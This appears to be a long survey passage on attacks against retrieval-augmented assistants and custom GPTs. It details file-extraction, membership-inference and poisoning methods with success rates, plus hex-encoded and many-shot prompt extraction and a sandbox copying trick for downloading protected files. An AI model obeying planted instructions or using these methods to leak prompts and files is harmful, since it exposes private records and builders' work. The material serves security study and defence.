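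The researchers attacked a store of 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another of 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The search returned two items per message. In one test, each message began with random text from the web, to simulate an attacker with no specific target. With GPT-3.5 as the model, 250 such messages retrieved 452 different emails, and 116 of the messages made the model copy at least 20 tokens. Messages that named a disease did better on the medical store, where 183 of 250 produced copied text and the researchers counted 148 extracts about the named disease.

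However, 250 messages that retrieve two emails each can reach at most 500 emails, or 0.1% of the store. That is almost no loss to the store's owner, but the harm may be serious for a patient whose conversation is among the 148 extracts.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, used a smaller store of 1,165 Wikipedia articles, totalling 1,569,000 words. All the articles were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't recite them from memory. The researchers sent 230 messages, built around old trivia questions, to ten open models. The overlap in words between the output and the retrieved text (ROUGE-L) was 80% for Llama 2 7B, 90% for Llama 2 70B and 99% for Qwen1.5 72B. They also compared four models before and after training to follow instructions, which raised the overlap by an average of 66 percentage points. The ability to follow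 instructions, which lets HR set up its assistant in plain English, therefore also makes the model copy files on request.

The same group then sent 100 messages each to two custom GPTs:

| Text in the GPT's files | Length | Share recovered | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Harry Potter book | 77,000 words | 41.73% | about 32,000 |
| Wikipedia collection | 1,569,000 words | 3.22% | about 51,000 |

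The second GPT leaked more text than the first, although the percentage leaked was much lower. The figure for the novel may also include some text the model memorized during training.

Most builders' files are closer in length to the novel. Take the manual of 100,000 tokens from earlier, which OpenAI's default settings split into 249 chunks, and suppose that each question retrieves ten chunks at random and the model copies all of them. After $n$ questions, the expected share of chunks that have leaked is

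$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{249}\right)^n$$

If each search chose chunks at random, the attacker would on average have 56% of them after 20 questions and 87% after 50. Real searches don't choose at random, so some chunks come up repeatedly and others never do. An attacker who wants the whole file has to choose questions that avoid repeats.

### Using one stolen passage to find the next

The attacker can't see the store and doesn't know its size, so she can't tell how much is left to steal. With newer methods, she uses what has already leaked to decide where to look next.

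According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), RAG-Thief gives each stolen chunk to a small model on the attacker's own computer, which predicts the text before and after it. These predictions become the next search texts. If a stolen chunk of HR's disciplinary guide ends partway through the rules on hearings, the predicted next paragraph will probably be similar enough to the real one to retrieve it. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automates the theft with an open model and uses keywords to explore the store. *SNAPRAG* (2026) uses no second language model and changes its queries token by token, favouring chunks it hasn't yet retrieved.

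Success rates from separate studies are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in the documents, embedding models, file-splitting methods and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran six attacks under the same conditions, with 200 queries each, on models that included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

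If the search returns $k$ chunks per query, an attacker who sends $N$ queries can obtain at most $kN$ different chunks. Let $C$ be the share of that maximum that her queries retrieve, and $T$ the share of queries that make the model repeat a large part of a retrieved chunk. Zhang and colleagues found that the leaked share $L$ of the maximum is close to the product:

$$L \approx C \times T$$

On the Enron emails, *Pirates of the RAG* reached $C = 85.7\%$ and $T = 99\%$ with GPT-5.1. Their product is 84.8%, and the measured leakage was 83.2%. The table shows the leakage from the same emails for five of the attacks. Each figure is a percentage of what 200 queries could have obtained, which is much less than the whole store.

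| Attack | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2024 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 0.1 |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024, with new questions | 36.8 | 69.4 | 38.8 |
| RAG-Thief | 3.3 | 44.4 | 64.4 |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 83.2 | 88.3 | 6.8 |
| IKEA (ordinary-looking questions) | 15.4 | 23.2 | 1.0 |

The oldest attack still works on two of the three models, but no attack works well on all three, mostly because of $T$. Zeng and colleagues' queries retrieved about the same share of emails from every model's store, but DeepSeek almost never followed their request to repeat the text. It followed RAG-Thief's request 97% of the time. A builder whose assistant refuses one such request therefore learns little about how it responds to other wordings.

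Models that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions tended to leak more (correlation 0.58). When the surrounding software rewrote the user's query, as OpenAI's search does, badly designed attacks retrieved more of the store. Summarising the retrieved text before the model read it reduced leakage considerably but made the answers less faithful to the documents.

### Theft through ordinary questions

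*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents IKEA, a method that extracts information through natural-looking questions instead of a conspicuous request to repeat everything in the context window. IKEA starts with keywords related to the assistant's topic and writes a question about each. It then uses the answers to decide which keywords to pursue and which neighbouring ones to try next. With HR's assistant, a question about disciplinary hearings might produce an answer that mentions final warnings and an appeals panel, and each of those would lead to another question. The attacker can then use the collected answers in place of the files.

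*Connect the Dots* (2026) uses a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them, to plan such questions. The attacker needs only a rough idea of the topic, which the assistant's public description often reveals. If it doesn't, the attacker can find out by asking one harmless question.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 leaked between 8% and 30% of the maximum in response to IKEA's 200 questions, depending on the document collection. These figures probably understate how much leaked, because they count only answers whose wording closely matches a retrieved chunk. If the assistant explains in its own words how HR decides on a dismissal, the measure may not count the answer, even though the attacker has the information she wanted.

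Zhang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that IKEA can get past filters that look for malicious requests. In a test with DeepSeek V3 and a collection of financial texts, adding a model that screened incoming questions for bad intent cut IKEA's leakage from 13.6% to 0.3%, so the screening model evidently flagged IKEA's questions as malicious.

An attacker also has to distinguish what came from the files from what the model already knew. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* describes an attack that does this by comparing the assistant's answers with those of an ordinary model that has no access to the files. Details that only the assistant can supply are likely to be private. A classifier trained on these differences identified the private parts of answers with over 90% accuracy when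 the files covered a single subject.

Some leaks happen without an attacker. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy with details from one patient's file. If HR's guide for managers describes a real case, an employee who asks what counts as gross misconduct could recognise a colleague in the answer.

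### Testing whether a document is in the store

Sometimes the attacker already has the document and wants to know only whether the assistant has it too. This is membership inference. *DCMI* (2025) defines it as a function that takes a document $x$, a private store $\mathcal{D}$ and whatever else the attacker knows, $\Omega$, and returns a yes or a no:

$$\mathcal{A}(x, \mathcal{D}, \Omega) \in \{0, 1\}$$

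Whether a document is in the store can itself be sensitive information. Suppose a hospital's assistant searches the records of patients in a trial of HIV drugs. A relative who finds a patient's referral letter could learn the diagnosis by establishing that the letter is in the store, even if the letter doesn't mention HIV. In a lawsuit, a company that suspects an employee of leaking a memo might use its own copy to check whether the opposing law firm's assistant has the memo in its files. If it does, that confirms the company's suspicion.

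The attack works because an assistant answers questions about a document better when it can look the document up. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. The attacker writes several varied questions about details in her copy.
2. She sends them to the assistant.
3. A program splits each answer into separate claims, and a model checks whether the document supports them. The program also notes when the assistant says it doesn't know.
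4. The program combines the results into a score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a yes.

*E-MIA* (2026) treats the same task as an exam. It extracts hard facts from the document, turns them into questions in four formats and marks the answers.

A small calculation shows how a handful of questions can be enough. Suppose the assistant answers each detailed question correctly with probability 0.8 if it has the document and 0.2 if it has to guess. If it gets four out of five right, the evidence in favour of the document being there is

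$$\frac{0.8^4 \times 0.2}{0.2^4 \times 0.8} = 4^3 = 64$$

to one, assuming that the answers are independent. If the attacker thought beforehand that the chance was 50%, she can now be 98% sure. If she is trying hundreds of letters, of which only 1% are in the store, the same result raises the chance for a given letter to only 39%. The attack is therefore more dangerous when someone already has a particular person in mind.

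The main problem is knowing how well the assistant would answer the questions without the document. It may have learned some of the facts in training, or the store may hold a different document with the same details, such as a later version of a contract. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a method that corrects for the difficulty of the questions by also putting them to a second retrieval system. The survey also reports that the attack becomes much stronger when the attacker can see the probabilities the model gave its words. An ordinary chat window doesn't show these probabilities, so users of a custom GPT have to work from the answers alone.

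### Why one chunk among thousands can decide an answer

Poisoning reverses the direction of the attack. The attacker puts text into the store and waits for someone else's question to retrieve it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for success. The search has to rank the planted text among its top results for the question, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. Therefore,

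$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

if the model wouldn't have given that answer anyway.

Suppose HR's store has 3,000 chunks, and a fraudster has added a paragraph to the insurer's booklet. An employee asks which number to call to claim for dental treatment. The similarity scores below are invented, but the ranking works as described earlier.

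| Rank | Content of the chunk | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted text that repeats the question and gives the fraudster's number | 0.92 |
| 2 | The insurer's real contact details | 0.74 |
| 3 | Limits on dental cover | 0.66 |
| 4 | How to claim for glasses | 0.61 |
| 5 | Deadlines for claims | 0.58 |
| 6 to 3,000 | Everything else | below 0.58 |

If the search returns five chunks, the other 2,995 never reach the model. HR could add another 10,000 chunks about company cars without changing the result, because none would rank above the planted text. The real contact details are less similar to the question because their author wrote them to inform the reader, without trying to match anyone's wording.

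The model now has two phone numbers to choose from. In Zou and colleagues' tests, when one of the five retrieved texts was planted and the rest were genuine, the model gave the false answer 44% to 54% of the time, depending on the collection. If that rate carried over to HR's assistant and the planted text were always retrieved, about half of the employees who ask would get the fraudster's number.

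### Five planted texts in a store of millions

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each collection and planted five short texts for each question. Each text consisted of the question followed by about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supported a false answer. The attacker could not read the store, query the model or run searches. The search returned five texts for each question. The success rates below are for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

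| Store | Texts in the store | Planted per question | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 5 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 5 | 91% |
| English Wikipedia in full, with the questions from the first row | 21,015,324 | 5 | 95% |

GPT-4 resisted no better, and the attack succeeded 97%, 93% and 92% of the time on the first three stores. The rates are so high because the planted texts filled nearly all five places, leaving the model almost no genuine text to compare them with. The scoring also counted any answer that contained the false name or number. Some of GPT-4's planted texts began with a phrase such as "in an alternate universe", and GPT-4 sometimes reported the false claim along with the correct answer. When people judged the answers on the first store, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

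The attack didn't depend on users choosing the exact words the attacker expected. After GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the success rates on the first three stores were 87%, 93% and 79%. Access to the embedding model's weights, which lets an attacker tune the text to the search, gave no clear advantage, with success rates of 97%, 94% and 90%.

Several later attacks, including *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *ToxicRAG* (2026), plant only one text per question. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) plants one in a store of 361,000 texts. Its strictest measure counts a success only if the false answer persists through three rephrasings of the question. *CamoDocs* (2026) planted ten documents for each of 100 questions, which together made up about 0.019% of a store of 5.2 million. Planting more could backfire, because the planted documents then form a dense cluster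 that a filter can detect.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested whether the five texts in PoisonedRAG work only in combination. The attack produced the false answer for 92 of 100 questions, and in 91 of those cases at least one planted text was enough on its own. This fits the lower rate that Zou and colleagues found for a single planted text. If each text has a 48% chance of working alone, the chance that at least one of five works is $1 - 0.52^5 \approx 96\%$, assuming independence. The extra texts crowd out genuine text and also give the attacker more chances to write one that works.

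By contrast, *RAGuard* (2026) reports success rates of only about 3% to 10% on Natural Questions, even though planted texts made up a far larger part of its test store. The rate fell from 10% at a poisoning level of 10% to 3% at a level of 20%. That drop may be chance, since the attack could affect only 33 to 190 questions in each condition. Still, the number of planted texts doesn't determine success. How well they match the question and how plainly they state the answer probably matter more.

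The number of genuine passages on the same point also matters. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis, cites a repeat of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that retrieving more documents brings in competing evidence when the number of planted texts is fixed. OpenAI's search returns 10 chunks by default, compared with five in Zou and colleagues' main tests, so one planted chunk would be a smaller part of what the model reads. This helps HR only if the other chunks give the right number, because chunks on unrelated topics such as glasses and deadlines don't contradict the fraudster's number.

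### False facts and planted instructions

A planted text can make a false claim or give the model instructions. Zou and colleagues compared the two by planting instructions to give the false answer whenever someone asked the chosen question. They also tested the parts of their own texts separately. Each cell shows the success rate, followed in brackets by the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted.

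| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| The false claim alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| The question and the false claim | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |

Repeating the question gets a text into the model's context, but only the false claim changes the answer, and on two of the stores the claim alone often isn't in the top five results. The instructions did worse than the full false texts, partly because the search found them less often. On HotpotQA, where the search found nearly all of both kinds, the gap was only six percentage points.

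That comparison used PaLM 2, and the gap has probably widened now that developers train models to ignore instructions in search results. This training doesn't address false claims, which contain no instructions. The model is supposed to rely on the files, and it can't tell from a phone number alone that the number belongs to a fraudster.

Planted instructions, when they work, can do a wider range of damage than false claims, which corrupt the answers to certain questions. An instruction could make the assistant reveal its system prompt or send the conversation to an outside service. Li and colleagues extracted agents' prompts with requests placed on web pages, and similar text in an uploaded file is a realistic threat to an assistant that follows it.

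The distinction isn't always sharp. The thesis on construction regulations also cites a study in which normal-looking reference material, placed in the store, led five open models to give harmful answers in most attempts. However, a planted text does seem to need to state its point outright. *Prevented is Not Protected* tested false answers that followed only from combining a planted passage with a genuine one. Among 311 candidate questions, it found only two clear successes with one search method, and none with Llama 3.1 70B.

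### What the attacker has to know and be able to write

The experiments give the attacker different powers, which decide whether the results apply to an assistant like HR's.

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | What she needs to write | Possible if only the builder can add files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by asking for repetition | Little or nothing, though the topic helps | Messages to the assistant | Yes, for any user |
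| Theft through ordinary questions | The general topic | Messages to the assistant | Yes, for any user |
| Membership inference | The text of the document | Messages to the assistant | Yes, for a user with a copy |
| Poisoning with false claims | Roughly what users will ask | Text in the store | Only through a file that the builder accepts, or as an insider |
| Poisoning with instructions | Roughly what users will ask, and what the assistant can do | Text in the store | Only through a file that the builder accepts, or as an insider |

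Attackers can steal files and carry out membership inference through the chat window alone, so restricting who can upload files doesn't prevent either attack. Some versions assume more access. The strongest attacker in *DCMI* has about 1,000 samples from the store, which few outsiders would have, but the weakest has none and sees only the answers.

Users of a custom GPT can't add to its knowledge files, and a document that one user attaches to a chat doesn't reach other users' chats. The realistic routes for poisoning HR's three files are the insurer's booklet, someone in HR with editing rights, and any template or guide that HR downloads from the web. The attacker has one chance, before the upload, and if that fails may have to wait a year for the next edition.

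She also has less control over the form of the text than researchers had in the laboratory. Zou and colleagues added each planted text to the store as a separate item. A paragraph hidden in a booklet shares a chunk with hundreds of tokens of genuine text, so the chunk's embedding reflects both and probably matches the question less closely. If the booklet is short enough for the platform to insert whole, though, the planted paragraph reaches the model with every question, regardless of how it would rank in a search.

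Zou and colleagues' attacker had to write the poisoned text without first questioning the system, and in that respect was weaker than a real attacker. An employee who wants to poison the HR assistant can question it, see how it answers and adjust her text.

The assumptions about writing fit much better when an assistant searches a source that many people can edit, such as a shared SharePoint site, a company wiki, a mailbox or the open web. Anyone who can save a page or send an email can plant a text, test it within hours and replace it if it fails. If HR connected its assistant to a site where every team posts its own guidance, a single employee could change what the assistant tells the other 399, who would think the answer came from HR.

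## Measurements of leakage from published assistants

Published assistants are harder to study than those built in the lab because outsiders usually can't check an answer against the original prompt or files. Several groups have still attacked custom GPTs in OpenAI's store. The best-known leakage rates they report are 46%, 98.8% and 100%, but these figures measure different things.

### The first alarm

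*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 216 GPTs within two months of the product's launch. OpenAI had made 16 of them, and the other 200 came from an online directory. The researchers sent each GPT handwritten requests, with up to three tries per attack, and counted an attack as successful if they got the information they wanted. They obtained the system prompt from 210 GPTs, or 97.2%, and files from every GPT they tried to get files from. All six failures were among the 96 GPTs without a code sandbox.

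The 100% success rate for files comes from only 24 GPTs. If the true rate were 88%, about one sample of 24 in twenty would still show 100%, since $0.88^{24} \approx 0.05$. The successes also varied in seriousness. One GPT without a sandbox printed the first 50 lines of a file in the chat, while GPTs with a sandbox could provide a converted copy of the file for download.

Before sending a GPT any requests, the researchers queried the interface from which the ChatGPT website fetches the GPT's description. The reply listed the names and sizes of the builder's files, which the website doesn't display. The researchers then asked the GPT for particular files by name. Later studies found much more in the data that the website receives but doesn't display.

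### Files in the network traffic

OpenAI's servers send a user's browser more than the answer shown on screen. The user can read the rest with the browser's developer tools or a program that records network traffic.

Yan, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem*, automated this with a tool called GPTs-Filtor. They took the 1,000 most popular GPTs in each of eight categories from a third-party directory. Of these 8,000 GPTs, 1,331 had files. The tool asked each of the 1,331 about its files, once in plain language and once with a terminal-style command, and recorded the traffic. 165 wouldn't open and 24 gave no usable response, which left 1,142.

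| What the tool found | GPTs | Share of all 1,331 with files | Share of the 1,142 that responded | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File details in the answer to a plain request | 813 | 61% | 71% | 4,565 |
| File details in the answer to a command | 885 | 66% | 77% | 5,306 |
| Full text of files in the traffic | 618 | 46% | 54% | 3,645 |

The third column gives the paper's own percentages, which in effect count the 189 untested GPTs as safe. The first two rows may overstate leakage, because the tool treated any answer without a refusal or a denial as a leak, even if the GPT had invented a list of files. The last row is more reliable because the text came straight from the server. That text included a bank's internal audit records of transactions.

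Only 4 of the 130 GPTs for writing (3%) leaked files in the traffic, which looks odd because the rate in the other categories was 32% to 59%. Yan and colleagues don't say which categories the 165 inaccessible GPTs belonged to. If most were in the writing category, that would explain the low figure better than unusually careful builders would.

### Five ways out for a file

The fullest account of how files leak is by Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*. They started with the store's descriptions of 651,022 GPTs, collected in July 2024 by searching for the 10,000 most common English words. About 24% of these GPTs, or 154,870, had files, with an average of four each. OpenAI's message limits would have stretched a conversation with every GPT in the collection over four to six years, so they chose the 1,000 most used and 500 at random, of which 1,466 were accessible.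 They found five routes:

| Route | What gets out | What the attacker does | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the store (metadata) | Number, types and ID codes of the files | Searches the store | All GPTs with files |
| Start-up data | Names, types and sizes | Sends any message | Part of every conversation |
| Retrieval traffic | Names and full text | Sends any message | 55% of the files in the tested GPTs |
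| Code sandbox | The original files | Gets the model to copy a file | 96% of tested GPTs with files and a sandbox |
| The assistant's own words | Names and text, sometimes invented | Asks the model | Names 84% accurate with a sandbox, 65% without |

The first three routes work without persuading the model to do anything, because the server sends the data and relies on the web page to hide it. Shen and colleagues got the same start-up data and retrieval traffic from a message containing a single space as from a request for files. A rule in the system prompt against discussing files has no effect, since the data arrives whatever the model writes. Security engineers call this flaw excessive data exposure. The proper fix is to make the server send less data, which only the platform can do.

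File names alone can reveal confidential information. If HR had uploaded a document called "Leeds closure timetable", an employee could have learned of the closure from the start-up data without asking about it.

The retrieval traffic is worse because it contains the documents themselves. It probably reflects the step where the platform puts short files directly into the context window. The files arrived smallest first until they totalled roughly 100,000 tokens. If HR's three files came to 60,000 tokens and its assistant worked like these GPTs, an employee who asked about annual leave would have received the whole disciplinary guide in her browser, although her screen showed only a sentence about leave.

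This limit explains why only about half of the PDFs leaked, compared with 89% of the Word files, which tend to be shorter. When Yan and colleagues checked 20 GPTs by hand, one GPT listed ten files in its answer, but they could extract only five from its traffic. They mention a setting that hides file lists from the conversation, but the other five files may instead have been too long.

### Copying a file to get round the lock

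The fourth route needs some cooperation from the model, but it relied mainly on a fault in the platform's permissions. When a GPT has a code sandbox, the platform places the knowledge files there so that the model's programs can read them. OpenAI let only the builder download these files, and anyone else who clicked on a link got an error message. But if a program in the sandbox saved the same content as a new file, the user could download the copy.

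Shen and colleagues tried to extract the original files from 450 randomly chosen GPTs that had them. They obtained 1,177 files from 284 of the 296 GPTs with the sandbox enabled, and none from the 154 without it.

In the collection, 83,208 GPTs had both files and a sandbox. At the same rate, about 80,000 of them would have leaked, plus or minus 2,000 for sampling error. That is 52% of all GPTs with files.

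Six of the 12 failures came from a technical fault that blocked every download. In the other six, the builder had instructed the GPT not to disclose its files, and the model followed that instruction. The retrieval traffic still exposed file content from these GPTs.

The researchers examined 566 of the downloaded PDFs and classed 163 (29%) as copyright infringements because they carried an explicit notice against reproduction. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, and training material for certification exams that cost over $2,000. Some builders may have had permission, but such a leak can clearly hurt a publisher that doesn't know the GPT exists.

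### Checking the assistant's word

Earlier studies counted a list of file names in an answer as a leak without being able to confirm that the files existed. Shen and colleagues could check the names against the start-up data and retrieval traffic, which contained the true ones.

| | Files | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs with a code sandbox | 4,515 | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.842 |
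| GPTs without one | 2,005 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.654 |

Precision is the share of reported file names that were right, and recall is the share of real files that the GPT reported. Some GPTs listed only part of their files, and others made files up. GPTs with a sandbox did better, probably because the model can run a program that lists the files in the folder and then copy the output into its answer.

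The check covers only file names. A model might name a file correctly but misquote it, or make up text for a passage it never received. A chat answer is therefore weaker evidence of a contract's exact terms than the text in the traffic, which matters to an attacker who wants those terms. Builders still have reason for concern because most of the names were real.

The researchers also ran small tests with their own files on two other platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. On Poe, a bot summarised its files on request, and any user could open a window showing the files' titles and text. On FlowGPT, they found nothing in the traffic, and the bot refused every request. So the leaks through the first four routes came from OpenAI's design, and an assistant that reads files can avoid them.

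### One sandbox for several GPTs

Another flaw put files at risk even when the GPT that held them was well protected. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI ran the code sandbox in a separate, isolated container for each user, but all the GPTs a user had open at the same time shared that container. When the researchers opened several GPTs with files one after another and listed the folder in the last one, it contained the files from all of them.

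An attacker could therefore open a GPT that refused to discuss its files, then open their own GPT, which had no such rule, and read the first GPT's files there. The first GPT's builder could not write instructions to prevent this.

The flaw also put users' files at risk. *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*, a post on the security blog Embrace the Red, reports that the same container also held files from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPTs could read and overwrite each other's files. If an employee had uploaded her payslip to ChatGPT for help with her taxes, a malicious GPT she opened afterwards might have been able to read it. Users did not share containers, so a stranger couldn't reach her files unless she used his GPT.

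OpenAI fixed this in May 2024, according to an update to the post. The copying trick that Shen and colleagues tested later is a separate fault, because it concerns a GPT's own files. A similar flaw to the old one may remain within a single conversation. In *Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who brought a second GPT into a chat with the first reports that files can pass between them if both have the sandbox. The user suggests switching the sandbox off in either GPT to prevent this. Nobody seems to have verified the report.

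### Instructions from 10,000 GPTs

Every GPT has instructions, so studies of prompt extraction can use larger samples. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 10,000 GPTs between July and October 2024. They chose the GPTs at random from three popularity bands in a directory of 100,000, so the sample includes many that hardly anyone used.

Their attack had three phases. They first asked plainly for the instructions, then disguised the request as another task, such as translation or a spelling check. In the last phase, they asked the GPT how it worked and had it help write a prompt for a similar chatbot. If up to ten tries failed in one phase, they moved on to the next.

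| Phase | GPTs attacked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10,000 | 9,515 |
| Disguised requests, automated | 485 | 161 |
| Disguised requests, revised by hand | 324 | 217 |
| Reconstruction over several messages | 107 | 54 |

The first three rows total 9,893 GPTs, or 98.9%, though the paper reports 98.8%. About a fifth of the sample had wording that forbade disclosure, and the plain requests worked on 77.5% of those.

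It is less certain how much the GPTs revealed, because the program recorded a success whenever an answer contained the standard sentence with which OpenAI opens every GPT's instructions. That sentence is publicly known, and some of the attack messages quote the start of it. Yu and colleagues show an answer that recites OpenAI's opening and stops just before the builder's own text. Wei and colleagues' test would count such an answer as a success, even though it reveals nothing the builder wrote. The 98.8% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of GPTs that revealed their builder's full text.

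Wei and colleagues checked their results by repeating the plain attack on 500 GPTs with different messages. For about 80% of the GPTs, the results were more than 90% alike on three measures of similarity. The laboratory experiments showed that agreement between attempts doesn't prove that a text is real, and here part of the agreement comes from OpenAI's standard text.

In a more convincing check, they built copies of GPTs from 50 of the prompts they had extracted by hand, then asked each copy and its original the same sample questions. Answers from the copy and the original had an average similarity in meaning of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for two answers from the original. But each copy also had the original's name and description. A GPT for writing cover letters will answer its sample questions in much the same way with or without its builder's detailed rules. A third set of GPTs with only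 the names and descriptions would have shown how much the extracted text contributed.

The collection also contained signs of copying, as twelve pairs of GPTs from different builders had practically identical instructions. Ten of the pairs were no longer accessible when the researchers checked again. Someone may have extracted the instructions, but two builders could also have taken the same text from a website, or one person could have used two accounts.

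### The most popular GPTs in 2025

In the newest of these measurements, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) attacked the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store, 96 in all. The GPTs ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5 at the time. In response to one basic request, 77 of them (80.2%) revealed their instructions.

They then tried twelve stronger attacks on the other 19 GPTs. Three well-known jailbreak patterns failed on all of them, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to resist those patterns. Encoding the request as hexadecimal numbers worked on 12. The best method, which put many examples of compliant answers before the request, worked on 16. That brings the number of GPTs that leaked to at least 93 of 96, or 97%.

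Only five of the 96 GPTs had knowledge files, with 24 files in total. A request for details of the files succeeded on all of them, and a similar request succeeded on all 40 tools that builders had added. The researchers got the same results when the request was in a document open in another program and the user just told the GPT to follow it.

A single programming assistant, Grimoire, held 17 of the 24 files, so the 100% is better read as five GPTs out of five. To check the answers' accuracy, Wu and colleagues rebuilt some GPTs with known contents and attacked the copies, which gave correct information about their tools and files. However, the researchers asked for details about the files rather than the files themselves. A GPT that names its files and explains what each is for leaks some information, but much less than one that provides the files.

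### Why 46%, 98.8% and 100% don't contradict each other

The table compares the main results. It leaves out *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) because its data on 14,904 GPTs is more relevant to the risks to users.

| Study | Tested | Sample | What counted as a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | 216 GPTs | Instructions obtained within three tries | 97.2% |
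| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | 24 GPTs with files | File content or a download within three tries | 100% |
| Su and colleagues | 2024 | 1,000 GPTs, mainly with data and file functions | Instructions in the answer | 92% |
| Su and colleagues | 2024 | The same 1,000 | File information in the answer | 41.2% |
| Wei and colleagues | July to October 2024 | 10,000 GPTs in three bands of popularity | OpenAI's standard opening in the answer, after up to ten tries per phase | 98.8% |
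| Yan and colleagues | 2024 or early 2025 | 1,331 popular GPTs with files | Full text of files in the traffic | 46% |
| Shen and colleagues | 2024 | 296 GPTs with files and a sandbox | Original files downloaded | 96% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 96 top-ranked GPTs | Instructions after a basic request | 80.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 24 files in five of those GPTs | Details of the files in the answer | 100% |

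The 98.8% figure concerns instructions and the 46% figure concerns files, so they could differ even if the researchers had used the same GPTs and methods. The two 100% results also concern files, but they are based on a weaker criterion for a leak than the 46% figure. A GPT with no sandbox and a 300,000-token manual as its only file would probably count as safe in Yan and colleagues' traffic test, because the manual is too long to appear there. It would also be safe from the copying trick. But if it told Wu and colleagues the manual's title and purpose, that would count as a leak in their study.

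For the same reason, the 41.2% doesn't show that GPTs were safer in early 2024. Su and colleagues calculated it over all 1,000 GPTs in their sample and don't report how many had files to leak. They also note that the GPTs that resisted had no code sandbox, the setting that determined whether downloads succeeded in Shen and colleagues' test.

Leakage also depends on the number of tries. If a single try works 36% of the time, at least one of ten independent tries works $1 - 0.64^{10} \approx 98.8\%$ of the time. Real tries aren't independent, since a GPT that refuses once is likely to refuse again, but the calculation shows how much repeated tries can help. For the same reason, the 80.2% from 2025 is poor evidence that GPTs had become safer. When Wu and colleagues added the best of their stronger attacks, the rate rose to 97%, almost the same as Yu and colleagues' rate from 2023.

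The studies also sampled different kinds of GPTs. Popular GPTs are more likely to have a builder who has thought about copying, while a random sample includes many that were made quickly and abandoned. None of the studies sampled private GPTs inside companies, such as HR's assistant. Colleagues used those through the same website, so they could presumably extract the contents in the same ways, but private files may be more sensitive than files in a public store.

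In all the studies, a persistent attacker could get at least part of the instructions from nearly every public GPT tested. File leakage depended more on the GPT's setup. A GPT with short documents and a sandbox had almost no protection in 2024, while one with a single long document and no sandbox leaked mostly the file's name and whatever text the model quoted.

### What OpenAI learned and what changed

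Yu and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. Shen and colleagues also reported theirs, and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but their paper doesn't mention a fix. Wei and colleagues wrote that they would report their attack methods and the risky GPTs they had found. The papers by Yan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues don't mention a report to OpenAI.

As well as the shared container, GPT descriptions seem to have changed. In 2023, they contained the names and sizes of a GPT's files, but by July 2024 they held only the files' number, types and ID codes. OpenAI may have removed the names and sizes in response to Yu and colleagues, but the browser still received both in the start-up data.

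The download problem lasted longer. In 2023, Yu and colleagues obtained files by asking for a converted version, which, like a copy, is a new file with the same content. About a year later, asking for an ordinary copy still worked on 96% of the GPTs with a sandbox.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since closed this route. In another forum thread, *Custom GPT code interpreter doesn't work on non-creator accounts*, a builder reports that his GPT's sandbox stops working for other people as soon as he adds a knowledge file. A new restriction on file access could cause this, but so could an ordinary bug.

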